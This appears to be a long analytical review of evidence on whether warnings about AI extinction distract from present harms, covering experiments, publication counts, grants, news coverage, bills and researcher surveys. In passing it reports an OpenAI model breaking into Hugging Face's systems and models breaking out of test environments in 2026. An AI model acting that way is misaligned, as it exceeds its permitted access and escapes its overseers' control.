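Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of whether warnings about extinction make people care less about what AI does now. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading about catastrophe made participants take it more seriously but did not consistently change how they rated present harms. The results are good evidence against a large effect on individual opinion but much weaker evidence against a small one. One of the three studies came very close to finding the drop in concern that critics describe.

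### Three studies with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

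Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi called this measure "capability" but came to suspect that people were confusing how probable a problem was with how bad it would be. In Study 2, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions.

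The table gives the changes that Hoes and Gilardi attribute to the headlines about existential risk. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
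| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

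The values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three or four significant results by chance. The adjustment makes the test for each result stricter, and an adjusted value below 0.05 counts as significant.

People who read the headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so the headlines clearly had some effect. These readers also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, which is the opposite of distraction, though after adjustment this result is significant only in Study 1.

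In Study 2, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). Critics would most expect an effect on this question, since a biased loan decision may look small next to the end of humanity. In Study 3, which had more participants, the rating was a statistically insignificant 0.11 points higher.

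The impact question may be a poor measure of seriousness. In Study 3, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, although it is hard to think of a larger impact than extinction. Perhaps they gave extinction a lower rating because they didn't believe it would happen, or perhaps they used the scale loosely. Either explanation would weaken both the result in the critics' favour and the later one against them.

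Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Their participants rated immediate risks as more likely, but *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that welcomes the study, points out that thinking a danger less likely is not the same as being less concerned about it. A homeowner may think a burst pipe is much more likely than a fire and still worry more about the fire.

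### Finding no effect and showing that there is none

The Study 3 result for impact, a rise of 0.11 with a p-value of 0.45, is easy to read as proof that the headlines made no difference. To see why it isn't, we can work out roughly how much uncertainty surrounds it. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.146. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

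0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

The data are therefore compatible with a rise of 0.40, with no change, and with a fall of 0.18. A fall of 0.18 would result if 18 of every 100 readers lowered their rating by one point and the others did not change theirs.

A high p-value can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. To show that there was no meaningful effect, researchers have to decide how large a fall in concern would matter and then check that the confidence interval excludes a fall that large. Study 3 rules out a fall of half a point from the headlines, but not a fall of a tenth of a point.

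A tenth of a point matters here because five headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability for catastrophe by only 0.31 on the same ten-point scale, and a side effect on other beliefs would probably be smaller. Hoes and Gilardi would have needed some 80,000 participants, about 17 times as many as in Study 3, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a tenth of a point with this design.

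The estimates for impact in Studies 2 and 3 differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce, so the differences between the studies may have mattered. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. Rating several statements about extinction may have made Study 3's control group think about catastrophe too, which would shrink any difference between the groups. A plain average of the two estimates is about −0.16, with an interval of roughly −0.36 to +0.05. Averaging such different studies is crude, but the result leans slightly towards distraction without establishing it.

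According to the article's title, existential risk narratives "do not distract", but its results section reports only that there is no consistent evidence that they do. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's news release about the study, Hoes says only that people do not automatically become less alert to current problems when long-term dangers are discussed. The data support these more cautious statements better than they support the title.

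### What one set of headlines can't show

Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so we can't tell whether the effects would build up or wear off over years of such stories. By 2024 all the groups, including the control group, had already lived through a year of heavy coverage of extinction warnings. If that coverage had made people care less about bias, comparing the groups could not reveal it.

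The experiment also left out one of the most likely causes of distraction, which is competition for reading time. A person with ten minutes to read the news may choose an article about extinction and skip one about biased hiring software. The experiment compared people who read about extinction with a control group that read nothing, so nobody had to give up a story about present harms.

Separate ratings have a similar problem because participants don't have to choose between dangers. A participant can rate both deepfakes and extinction 9 out of 10, but if she has time to write only one letter to her representative, she has to pick a subject. Her choice could change while her ratings stayed the same. A better test would randomly assign people to read about extinction or something else and then give them, say, $10 to divide among charities that work on different dangers.

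Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, whether they supported policies to govern AI. The article's main text gives no results for these measures, only for the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

Most participants presumably had no strong commitment to either side. One reader who commented on the LessWrong post thought the finding plausible for people with a superficial interest in AI, but had seen people firmly in one camp dismiss the concerns of the other. If so, an average across the public could miss an effect among researchers and campaigners, who have far more influence over what gets studied and funded. Another reader noted that Hoes and Gilardi draw a conclusion only about whether warnings of existential risk reduce concern about present harms, and not about the reverse. Their design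 included a group that read about immediate dangers, so it could also test whether such stories reduce concern about extinction, but the article gives regression results only for the headlines about existential risk.

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the dangers of treating chatbots as people, still relied on it in September 2026. The review cites the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

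### Whether people have a limited amount of worry

Climate psychologists have studied a similar question for longer. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It seemed to fit the recession that began in 2008, when worries about money appeared to displace concern about climate change and more people doubted that the problem was real or serious.

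The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test of the idea that worry is strictly limited, which implies that concern about the climate should have fallen sharply. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19.

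What people talked about changed much more. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 0.145% of tweets with a UK location contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020 the figure was 0.064%, a fall of more than half. Only about 1.5% of all tweets contained "covid", so the fall is probably too large to be explained by tweets about the virus increasing the total. Some of the fall may have happened because the pandemic interrupted the climate protests people had been tweeting about.

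Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China worried more about COVID-19 and gave it more attention, they gave less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but see little evidence that worry is limited in the same way.

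Not all the evidence agrees. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, calls the findings mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice* describes a May 2020 survey in Austria in which the people least willing to make sacrifices for the environment included both those who were very worried about the pandemic's economic effects and those who had no economic worries. The second group's answers are hard to explain with a finite pool of worry, because these people should have had the most worry to spare.

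Anxiety about one danger may also make people more anxious about others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts this "affect-generalization" hypothesis with the finite pool. The hypothesis would explain why people in Study 1 rated AI as more capable of immediate harm after reading about extinction. Worry seems more likely to spread between two dangers of AI than between a virus and the climate, because a reader alarmed by one story about AI may come to distrust the technology in general.

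Critics can still find support in the climate research, because "distraction" ordinarily means a loss of attention. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believe when asked about bias or job losses. Evensen and colleagues' data suggest that such beliefs can hold steady while people talk about the subject half as much. Politicians who respond to what voters are talking about might then drop an issue that voters still consider serious. But a pandemic that closes schools and kills relatives is a far greater shock than any warning about AI has been, so warnings about AI may displace far less attention.

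### Which warnings move people to act

Since Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, several groups have tested which warnings about AI persuade people to act. Most of this work comes from organisations that want the public to demand stricter rules.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so a typical participant saw each message three or four times.

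Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The mental health average was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can make a whole subject look unpersuasive.

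Trippenbach and colleagues measure only how messages compare with each other, so their method can't quite support their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Participants had to pick the most and least compelling of four messages, even if they would have signed a petition after reading any of them or ignored them all. Existential risk could therefore rank last among the six themes and still engage people, while jobs could rank first without doing so. Picking a message on a screen is also easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

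The ranking also measures how compelling people found each message, whereas Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such messages change concern about present harms. A woman who finds the extinction message the least compelling might still be more worried about her job after reading it, less worried or just as worried as before. Everyone in the test saw messages on many themes, so there was no comparison group that hadn't been shown messages about extinction.

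The ranking still matters to the wider dispute. If warnings about extinction persuade few people, they are unlikely to make many people worry less about other problems. But if a campaign can afford only one advertisement, and one about jobs would attract twice as many supporters as one about extinction, choosing extinction would reduce political support for addressing present harms, even if no reader became less concerned about them.

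Trippenbach and colleagues think public anger about present harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, could lead to compulsory testing before release and independent audits, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. Their evidence shows which messages Americans preferred, but not whether laws made in response to present harms would later be expanded to protect against larger ones.

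*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a preregistered trial in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index from 0 to 100, texts about environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

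Extinction did badly in both tests, but the theme that did best differed. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include environmental harm among their six themes. If they had, jobs might have come second in their test too. The British petition called for regulating AI, so people could sign it without choosing between present harms and extinction. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a Manifund proposal to fund such experiments, Social Change Lab said it wanted to find strategies that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. That is a reasonable aim, but a trial designed to find the most persuasive message might not measure how each message affects concern about other issues.

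Good news about AI may also reduce concern about present harms. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to companies that adopt AI. The experiment covered only environmental effects, but it suggests that optimism about AI may weaken support for action on present harms more than warnings of catastrophe do.

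Some campaigners now put present and future dangers into a single story. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI as they heard them. The story that worked with men and women on both sides began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and ended with possible catastrophes. So people can accept both kinds of warning together. But Engagious didn't play a comparable group the same story without the ending, so the tests can't show whether the ending strengthened or weakened people's concern about jobs and children.

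## What records of research, funding, media attention and lawmaking show

Since 2020, research on AI ethics has grown, though far more slowly than research on AI safety. After the extinction warnings of 2023, some groups that work on present harms received larger grants, and members of the US Congress kept introducing bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The strongest sign that concern about future AI displaces work on present harms comes from large AI companies, which publish little about bias or misinformation in the products they sell. But commercial motives may explain this neglect just as well as fear of superintelligence does.

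### Two groups that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", or of ethics research, such as "disparate impact", and had a language model remove papers that were about something else. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both.

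They then linked researchers who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They measured "homophily", the share of links that join two people in the same field. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl work on safety and each has written with the other two, which makes three links. Dina, Emil and Fay work on ethics, and Emil has written with both Dina and Fay, which makes two more. Carl and Dina have also written together, so there are six links.

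Five of the six links stay within a field, so overall homophily is 83%. Three of the safety researchers' four links (75%) stay within safety, and two of the ethics researchers' three links (67%) stay within ethics. The link between Carl and Dina is included in both fields' counts and lowers both percentages, but it counts only once in the total, so the overall figure is higher than either.

Roytburg and Miller's real figures are almost the same: 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half the links would stay within a field.

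However, the method itself creates some of this separation. Roytburg and Miller assigned researchers to a field by the terms in their papers, including the papers they wrote together. When two people write a paper about reward hacking, it counts towards placing both of them in the safety group. Roytburg and Miller also describe the links within a field as joining people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but 51% of the 4,564 researchers in the network had used terms from both lists. Every link between the fields must include at least one of these mixed researchers, because someone who has written only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers.

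A few researchers provide most of the connections between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of those chains. (Their abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.) When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration would therefore exist without any divide between the fields, because it comes from a few prolific people who co-author widely.

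The distances between researchers do not differ dramatically either. A chain of five or fewer links connects 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

The separation between the two fields is also poor evidence that one is displacing the other. Researchers in two fields can ignore each other while both fields grow, or while one loses funding to the other. If researchers moved from ethics to safety, the fields could even look closer, because those who switched would keep their old co-authors and gain new ones, linking the two groups.

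Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score the content of 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how much each one engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged", 59 papers as building bridges and 32 as confrontational. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores can't establish intent, since there is no particular reason to discuss fairness in a paper on making chatbots harder to trick. The number of confrontational papers is more informative. They make up less than 1% of the total, so the public quarrel has barely entered the research literature.

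### Safety grew faster, but ethics grew too

The best data on growth come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study that criticises AI safety for ignoring harm to Black people. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

| Papers accepted | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
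| Neither | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |
| **All** | **6,946** | **20,160** |

Over the whole period, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of the total rose by 1.4 percentage points, which is not what we would expect if safety research had crowded out ethics research. The share of papers on safety rose by 5.9 points, while the share on neither subject fell by 7.3. So if safety papers displaced anything, it was mostly other AI research, such as work on making models faster or more accurate.

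Critics can point to a different trend in the same numbers. Ethics fell from 90% of the two fields' combined papers in 2020 to 49% in 2025. The mix of responsible AI research has therefore changed a lot, and Silva is right that safety has become more prominent. But a field can lose prominence in this way without losing any researchers or grants.

Safety papers can also displace ethics papers while the number of ethics papers grows. Ethics papers made up between about 5% and 7% of the total throughout the period. If, without the boom in safety papers, they had reached 7% in 2025, the conferences would have published 1,411 of them instead of 1,213, which means the boom displaced nearly 200. If they had instead stayed at their 2020 share of 4.6%, there would have been only 923, which means the boom coincided with 290 extra ethics papers. Both assumptions are reasonable, and we can't tell from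 the counts which is right.

The conferences on machine learning and language technology provide some better evidence for the critics. Silva reports that ethics fell to 4.2% of papers there in 2025, while safety reached 6.4%. If safety research were crowding out ethics research, ethics would fall as safety surged, as it did here. But ethics probably fell from a recent peak, because its share in 2020 seems to have been even lower. Over the six years, about 85% of the papers at the three specialist ethics conferences counted as ethics research. If that was also true in 2020, ethics made up only about 3% of papers at the other conferences that year.

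Changing labels may explain part of the fall. Under Silva's rules, a paper about a language model's social bias normally counts as ethics, but it counts as safety if it mainly treats the bias as a problem for the model's guardrails. If a researcher kept studying racist chatbots but began to describe the work in terms of guardrails, the new papers would have counted as safety instead of ethics.

Silva also examined research on race, where neglect would do particular damage. The number of ethics papers that focus on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, remaining between 5% and 7% of ethics research. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mentioned race at all. This is strong evidence that safety researchers have not taken up the subject, but not that they pushed it aside, since work on race grew as fast as the rest of ethics research.

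### What safety researchers actually study

Most published safety research is not obviously about the long-range risks that the distraction claim concerns. Silva found that 72% of safety papers fell under interpretability (trying to explain how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training (teaching models to behave as people intend). Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about AI that schemes or deceives, controlling untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons.

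*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from older research. Its two authors selected 383 papers from 2,783 candidates, most of which they found in academic databases in November 2023. They sorted the selected papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training pictures that cause an image classifier to make mistakes. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers that argued directly about superintelligence and extinction.

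Both studies probably understate the amount of long-range work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. Silva excluded workshops, preprints and industry reports. The earlier review left out most preprints and all forum posts, although safety researchers often publish first in preprints and on forums.

A paper's subject also doesn't show why someone wrote it. A student who fears superintelligence might write a thesis on interpretability when she would otherwise have studied hiring software. Present harms would then have one fewer researcher, even though her thesis never mentions superintelligence. Her methods could make up for some of that loss if they later help an auditor discover why a bank's algorithm rejects certain applicants.

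The ratio of ethics papers to safety papers also depends on what counts as safety. Silva compared classifications for 4,317 papers that were also in Roytburg and Miller's collection. Silva largely agreed with them about ethics, but counted as safety only 27.3% of the papers they had classified that way. Silva classified most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. This is why Roytburg and Miller find the two fields about equal in size over the six years, while Silva finds nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. When a ratio is quoted as proof of neglect, readers need to know which definition it uses.

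### Research inside AI companies

Companies are a harder test of the claim that there is no trade-off, because their research staff is limited. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities, all dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, usually before release, while attention to bias declined.

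Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to eight areas in which deployed AI could do serious damage, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. They found such terms in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. After dividing credit for joint work between institutions, they counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation. They counted 6 company papers on how models influence or exploit people, for example through flattery, and none from either group on addiction to chatbots.

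Crowding out would produce this pattern, and Strauss and colleagues partly blame long-range thinking for it. In their view, researchers who worry about existential risk see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study it in the laboratory and pay less attention to what happens when a hospital buys it. They also blame commercial incentives, because a company that publishes evidence of bias in its own product gives lawyers something to use against it.

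Their data can't separate the two causes, but there are some reasons to think commerce matters a great deal. They report that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from universities. The neglect therefore includes Meta, whose president of global affairs at the time of the 2023 warnings was openly sceptical about extinction. The study probably undercounts Meta's papers, though. Universities have no products to protect, yet they did only slightly better in the eight areas. One likely reason is that companies don't share their records of how people use the systems.

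Published papers are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in publication between 2023 and 2024, which was especially steep at Google DeepMind. A company's bias team may still be working even if it no longer publishes. To find out whether long-range work replaced work on bias, we would need to know how many people each team employed and where they went when their team shrank.

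### Money from foundations

At least two well-known organisations that work on present harms had no trouble renewing their grants after the spring of 2023, when the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction made headlines. If fear of extinction had diverted donations, such organisations should have found renewal harder. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

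In November 2023 ten American philanthropies also announced they would spend more than $200 million on efforts that deal largely with present harms, though they did not say over how many years. Foundations continued to fund critical research after that. For example, the Sloan and McGovern foundations and the Omidyar Network funded the study by Strauss and colleagues.

These grants make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they are weak evidence against a smaller effect. Foundations often take months to decide, so grants made in August 2023 may reflect priorities set before the warnings. Donors would also drop famous organisations last. If a foundation's trustees became more interested in superintelligence and turned down a small charity as a result, the rejection would not appear in any list of awards.

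Much of the money for AI safety may come from donors who would never have funded work on present harms. Safety work is more likely to displace work on present harms within a single budget, such as that of a science ministry that has to pay for both research on frontier models and audits of welfare software. A national total could rise every year while the ministry cut its audits, so researchers would have to follow the same budget over time to detect the displacement.

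### News coverage and public interest

News coverage would show crowding out if stories about bias, privacy or jobs became scarcer whenever stories about extinction became common. Studies of the news have mostly measured how much coverage each kind of risk gets overall. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the articles that a language model identified as reporting harm from AI, 50.6% covered risks to society and 32.9% covered legal risks and threats to people's rights. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% and environmental risks in 1.86%.

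Articles on societal risks therefore outnumbered those on existential risks by seven to one, in a period that included the wave of warnings in 2023. This suggests that extinction did not dominate the news for long. But a total for nearly three years could hide a month in which it did, and the period ended well before the wave of September 2026. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mainly because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared.

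In a companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers used a different set of categories. Socioeconomic and environmental harms got the most coverage. In the United States, left-leaning outlets concentrated on those harms and right-leaning outlets on criminals and others who misuse AI, and neither focused mainly on extinction.

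In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) examined 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published in the year before generative AI took off. They report that the newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current effects more than speculation about the future. Present concerns seem to have dominated both before and after the boom, although the studies of the two periods sorted articles too differently for us to measure any change.

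According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2018 study of British news found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. An editor who wanted more room for stories about present harms, such as an investigation of hiring software, could find much more of it by cutting coverage of product launches than by cutting stories about human extinction.

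Google searches give a rough idea of what the public was curious about. If fear of extinction had crowded out other worries about AI, searches for those worries should have fallen after the warnings of spring 2023. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the warnings than in the months between the launch of ChatGPT and the warnings, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons were lower. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, adjusted for general interest in AI, more interest in extinction went with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and less in copyright. Most other topics showed no clear relationship. Other events could have affected both kinds of search, so even the clearer results may be coincidence.

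Some critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings, among them the linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. Journalists who wanted a sceptic's view knew to contact them. This made the critics more visible, but it perhaps helped their causes less, because someone who follows Bender for the debate about extinction may never read about biased software.

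### Bills, laws and company rules

Bills on present harms did not become rarer or stall more often in the US Congress in the months after the 2023 warnings, as they would have if work on frontier models had crowded them out. Between June and November, members of both parties introduced bills on legal liability for AI content, privacy, workers' rights, labels for AI-made material, election interference, deepfakes and transparency. President Biden's executive order that October also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

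A member of Congress can introduce a bill in an afternoon, but hearings, drafting and votes take months. Even if long-range risks used up committee time, members could still introduce seven bills on present harms, and all seven could die in committee. A better test of distraction would follow bills on deepfakes or discrimination through each stage and compare them with bills unrelated to AI, which compete for the same time. International meetings have even less time to divide among topics. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round-table discussions about risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together.

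Silva argues that politics has shifted from harms to the public towards catastrophic risks, and cites California's and New York's 2025 laws on frontier models. Those laws show that lawmakers are giving more attention to long-range concerns, but not that they are giving less to present harms. Counting laws would not settle the question either, because five laws that each ban one kind of deepfake may do less for the public than a single law that lets people sue over automated discrimination.

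Environmental policy has a longer record of an immediate harm competing with a more distant one for attention. Burning fuel causes air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and warms the climate, with the worst effects still to come. During three decades of growing concern about the climate, the share of deaths linked to air pollution fell in richer countries but not in the poorest. So concern about the climate did not stop progress against air pollution, though it may have slowed it. Rich countries had also brought much of their air pollution under control before they began to worry about the climate, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

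The leading developers have also set rules for themselves, in safety frameworks that say which dangerous abilities in a model would oblige them to act. According to Silva, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, and most contain no such trigger for discrimination. Under most of them, a company might have to delay releasing a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, but not one that gave worse advice to Black users. Two companies do cover discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and the Canadian developer Cohere includes discriminatory results among the harms it assesses.

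NVIDIA and Cohere show that a company can address both kinds of danger in one framework, so other companies can't claim that doing so is impossible. If one of those other companies had firm rules on discrimination and dropped them when it turned to catastrophic risks, protection against present harms was lost. If it never had such rules, its framework left people who face discrimination no better or worse protected than before.

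## What researchers, practitioners and the public say they prioritise

In one survey, about one in thirty AI researchers named existential risk as the thing that worried them most about AI. In another, at least half of the researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more. The two results are compatible, because people can think a danger is serious without putting it first. Researchers and the public both tend to put misuse and other nearer harms ahead of extinction when they have to choose, but many take both kinds of danger seriously.

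### Two large surveys of researchers

In the autumn of 2023 AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It had working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 responses (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each participant answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the chance that future advances in AI would cause this, 10% for the chance that it would result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the chance that future advances in AI would cause it within the next hundred years.

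The second median is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording apparently made a large difference. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. The 5% figure shows that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it is a poor measure of how large the danger is.

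The press also often shortened the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that gave researchers' view as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered "severe disempowerment", which would include a world where everyone survives under a permanent machine dictatorship. AI Impacts admits in its *FAQ* about the survey's methods that it isn't clear how much of the probability participants meant for literal extinction.

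The same survey asked 1,345 of the participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations got 73%, as did dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Worsening economic inequality got 71%. The answers don't show whether participants rated a scenario highly because it seemed especially likely or because it seemed especially disastrous.

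The survey also found that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but it defined this research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, not just work on superintelligence. One version of the question gave measuring and reducing bias as an example, which made no significant difference to the answers. Participants showed less support for prioritising one long-range problem. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called this very important or among the most important problems in the field. But participants didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

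AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 2023 estimates predate the models that broke out of test environments in 2026, and they can't show what researchers think now.

University College London (UCL) surveyed even more researchers and asked them a very different question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which they answered in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 survey responses from June and July 2024. The research team sorted 3,718 answers to this question into categories, giving some answers two or three labels.

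| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental damage | 1.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure for existential risk, which they round to 3%, as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. It shows that few researchers put existential risk first. But no worry came close to a majority, and bias, a central subject of AI ethics, was only about one percentage point ahead of existential risk.

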